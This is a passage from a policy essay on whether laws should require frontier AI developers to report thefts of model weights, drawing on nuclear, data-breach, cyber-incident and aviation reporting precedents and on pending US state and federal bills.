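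The nuclear industry shows how a report can fail. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. Nobody was hurt, and both the regulator and the reactor's manufacturer investigated, but neither got a clear warning to operators at other plants. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island made much the same mistake after a similar valve stuck open, and part of the reactor core melted.

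US rules on lost or stolen radioactive material are probably the closest precedent for reporting stolen weights. A company must phone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission immediately if the missing amount is above a set level and members of the public could be exposed. It has 30 days to report smaller amounts that are still missing. The company must report even if nobody has fallen ill, but the limits exclude trivial losses. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors can sometimes recover radioactive material and secure it again, while stolen weights may already have been copied.

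Data breach laws provide one of the few measurements of how much early notice helps. US laws require companies to warn people when their personal data is stolen, without waiting for anyone to misuse it. In 2011, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti compared states that adopted these laws at different times and estimated that the laws cut identity theft from data breaches by about 6% on average. The gain was modest even though people who are warned can cancel a card or freeze their credit. Nobody can disable stolen model weights in a similar way, so the estimate shows that early notice can reduce harm but is a poor guide to how much it would help after a theft of weights.

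### Would trivial reports swamp the office?

Regulators risk getting too many reports. In 2018, soon after new European data protection rules took effect, the British data regulator was getting about 500 calls a week on its breach line. In roughly a third of them, the caller and the regulator's staff concluded that the breach was too minor to report.

But that regulator covered almost every organisation in Britain, whereas there are probably a few dozen frontier developers at most. When CISA proposed its critical infrastructure rule in 2024, it expected about 210,000 reports from about 316,000 organisations over the period it studied, or about two for every three. At that rate, 30 AI developers would file about 20 reports over the same period. The true number could be many times higher, because these developers attract more skilled attackers than the average company, but a small team could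 still manage it.

A clause as broad as the FRONTIER Act's could still produce many trivial reports, since it covers any unauthorised access to weights, however brief. A materiality test would remove most of them. Moran's "credible prospect" is one such test for attempted thefts, and New York's original test of increased risk is another. Both leave a developer some room to persuade itself that an event doesn't count. A test based on quantity, like the one for radioactive material, would leave less. For example, the law could require a report whenever an intruder had been able to read the weights and enough data had left the developer's systems to hold a compressed copy. The developer could often check both conditions from its logs within a few days.

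Agreeing on the wording may take longer than it should. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compares "critical safety incident" with the 2022 law behind CISA's rule, which four years later still lacked a settled definition of what companies must report. That delay is a good argument for putting a simple test in the statute itself. It is a weaker argument for the harm condition, because lawyers could dispute the meaning of "results in" for just as long.

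Other rules can further reduce the burden of reporting. The EU Code lets a company combine similar incidents in one report if they happen within the reporting period. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* charges large developers for the cost of administering the law, so taxpayers don't have to fund the office's entire budget.

### Early reports are often wrong

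A developer that reports within 72 hours will sometimes be mistaken about what happened, and may occasionally report a theft that never happened. Its engineers would also have to help write the report while trying to remove the intruder.

A Chinese break-in at Microsoft in 2023 shows how long even a careful company can be wrong about a theft. The attackers used a stolen signing key to read email accounts at more than 20 organisations, and the State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. In September, Microsoft published how it thought the attackers had probably got the key. By November it had told a federal review board that this account was inaccurate, but it did not correct the public version until the following March, after the board had questioned it repeatedly.

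Waiting six months would not have prevented this error, and the board's questions helped to correct it. A mistaken early report also does less damage if it is confidential, because it does not move a share price. All three state laws let developers amend their reports. Moran's bill requires updates as important information comes in, and requires Commerce to design the system to handle incomplete first reports. Mandatory updates are better for thefts, because a company that later finds out it lost a more dangerous model than it first thought has little reason to volunteer the news.

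The first report can also be short. In an hour, an engineer could supply the few facts that the state laws require, though legal review might take longer.

### A new target for spies

A file of reports on stolen weights would interest any intelligence service, because a thief could learn from it which defences had failed and whether the victim had noticed. Hackers have broken into government systems before. In the same 2023 break-in, the attackers read the emails of Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, and both House bills would send reports to the Commerce Department. In January 2024 hackers got into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans, although CISA found no evidence that they took anything.

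This objection is much stronger against detailed written reports than against telling a few officials that a theft has happened. The developer could give the basic facts over a secure line and keep the technical evidence on its own premises, where investigators could read it. The FRONTIER Act's short first report is safer in this respect than the one in Moran's bill, which would describe the safeguard that failed. That description would help analysts, but it would also be useful to another thief.

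Requiring harm before a theft must be reported makes this problem rarer but no less serious. A report filed after a death goes into the same computers, and the weakness it describes may still exist.

### Companies that would rather not know

The most difficult objection is that a strict reporting duty could discourage good monitoring. A developer with excellent logs would have more to report than a careless rival, and might look worse to customers and regulators. Some companies would respond by keeping fewer records or closing an investigation early.

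Limiting how reports can be used against the people who file them can encourage reporting. In American aviation, a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. Denmark went further in 2001 with a law that made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers, but confidential and free of punishment. Danish air traffic control received about 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. A broader idea of what to report may explain part of the rise, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

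Moran's bill borrows this approach by keeping reports out of court and out of regulators' cases against the company. The protection may work less well for AI developers than for pilots, who mainly fear losing a licence that the government can promise not to take away. An AI company also fears losing customers and investors, which the government can't protect it from.

A reporting duty therefore works best alongside some check on whether companies are looking for thefts. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and an auditor could check whether the developer logs who opens its weights and how much data leaves its systems. The law could also start the reporting deadline when a company should have known of a theft, so that ignoring an obvious alarm would not delay it. New York and Illinois come close to this with their "reasonable belief" test, but for weights they apply it only after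 an injury.

The harm condition has the same flaw, because it gives a company that knows about a theft a reason not to look for victims.

### What could an authority do with a report?

In the March example, federal agencies would have the most to offer. The NSA and the FBI could compare the break-in with others and might identify the foreign service behind it. They could warn other developers and the cloud companies that host their models. If the copy was on a server in the United States or a friendly country, the police might be able to seize it, though they could never be sure it was the only copy. Prosecutors could charge the thieves, and the government could impose sanctions on a company that used the model.

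A state emergency office could do much less about a foreign intelligence service. It could prepare hospitals and laboratories if the stolen model had dangerous biological capabilities, and it could pass the report to the federal government, which Illinois law expressly allows. This is a useful fallback while there is no federal duty to report, but reporting directly to the agencies able to act would be faster.

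The House bills would give Commerce different powers. Under Moran's bill, the Secretary could share a report with intelligence agencies, and could inspect a developer's records and issue subpoenas to check whether it had complied with the reporting rules. The FRONTIER Act contains no general power to demand records about an incident, so the Under Secretary would depend heavily on what the developer chose to include in its report. The Under Secretary could order an outside assessment of the largest developers, and the assessors would have access to the company's staff and systems.

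Neither bill creates a permanent body to investigate serious incidents and publish the lessons, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for air crashes. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which questioned Microsoft, was an attempt to create such a body for cybersecurity. It had no subpoena power and no law of its own to protect it, and the government disbanded it in January 2025 while it was studying Chinese break-ins at American phone companies.

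The RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act both include a simple, useful requirement that large developers give officials the names of three contacts. If one company reported a theft, an official could call the other companies' contacts the same day and tell them what to look for.

New York could start receiving reports of thefts that have not yet hurt anyone without changing its definition of an incident. Its office can approve a federal rule or guidance document on catastrophic risk if the reporting requirements are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that chose to follow the federal version would have to send New York a copy of every incident report that version required. If the federal version made thefts reportable before they caused harm, New York would receive those reports too. No such federal standard exists yet, and a developer would have to decide that following a single set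 of rules was worth filing the extra reports.
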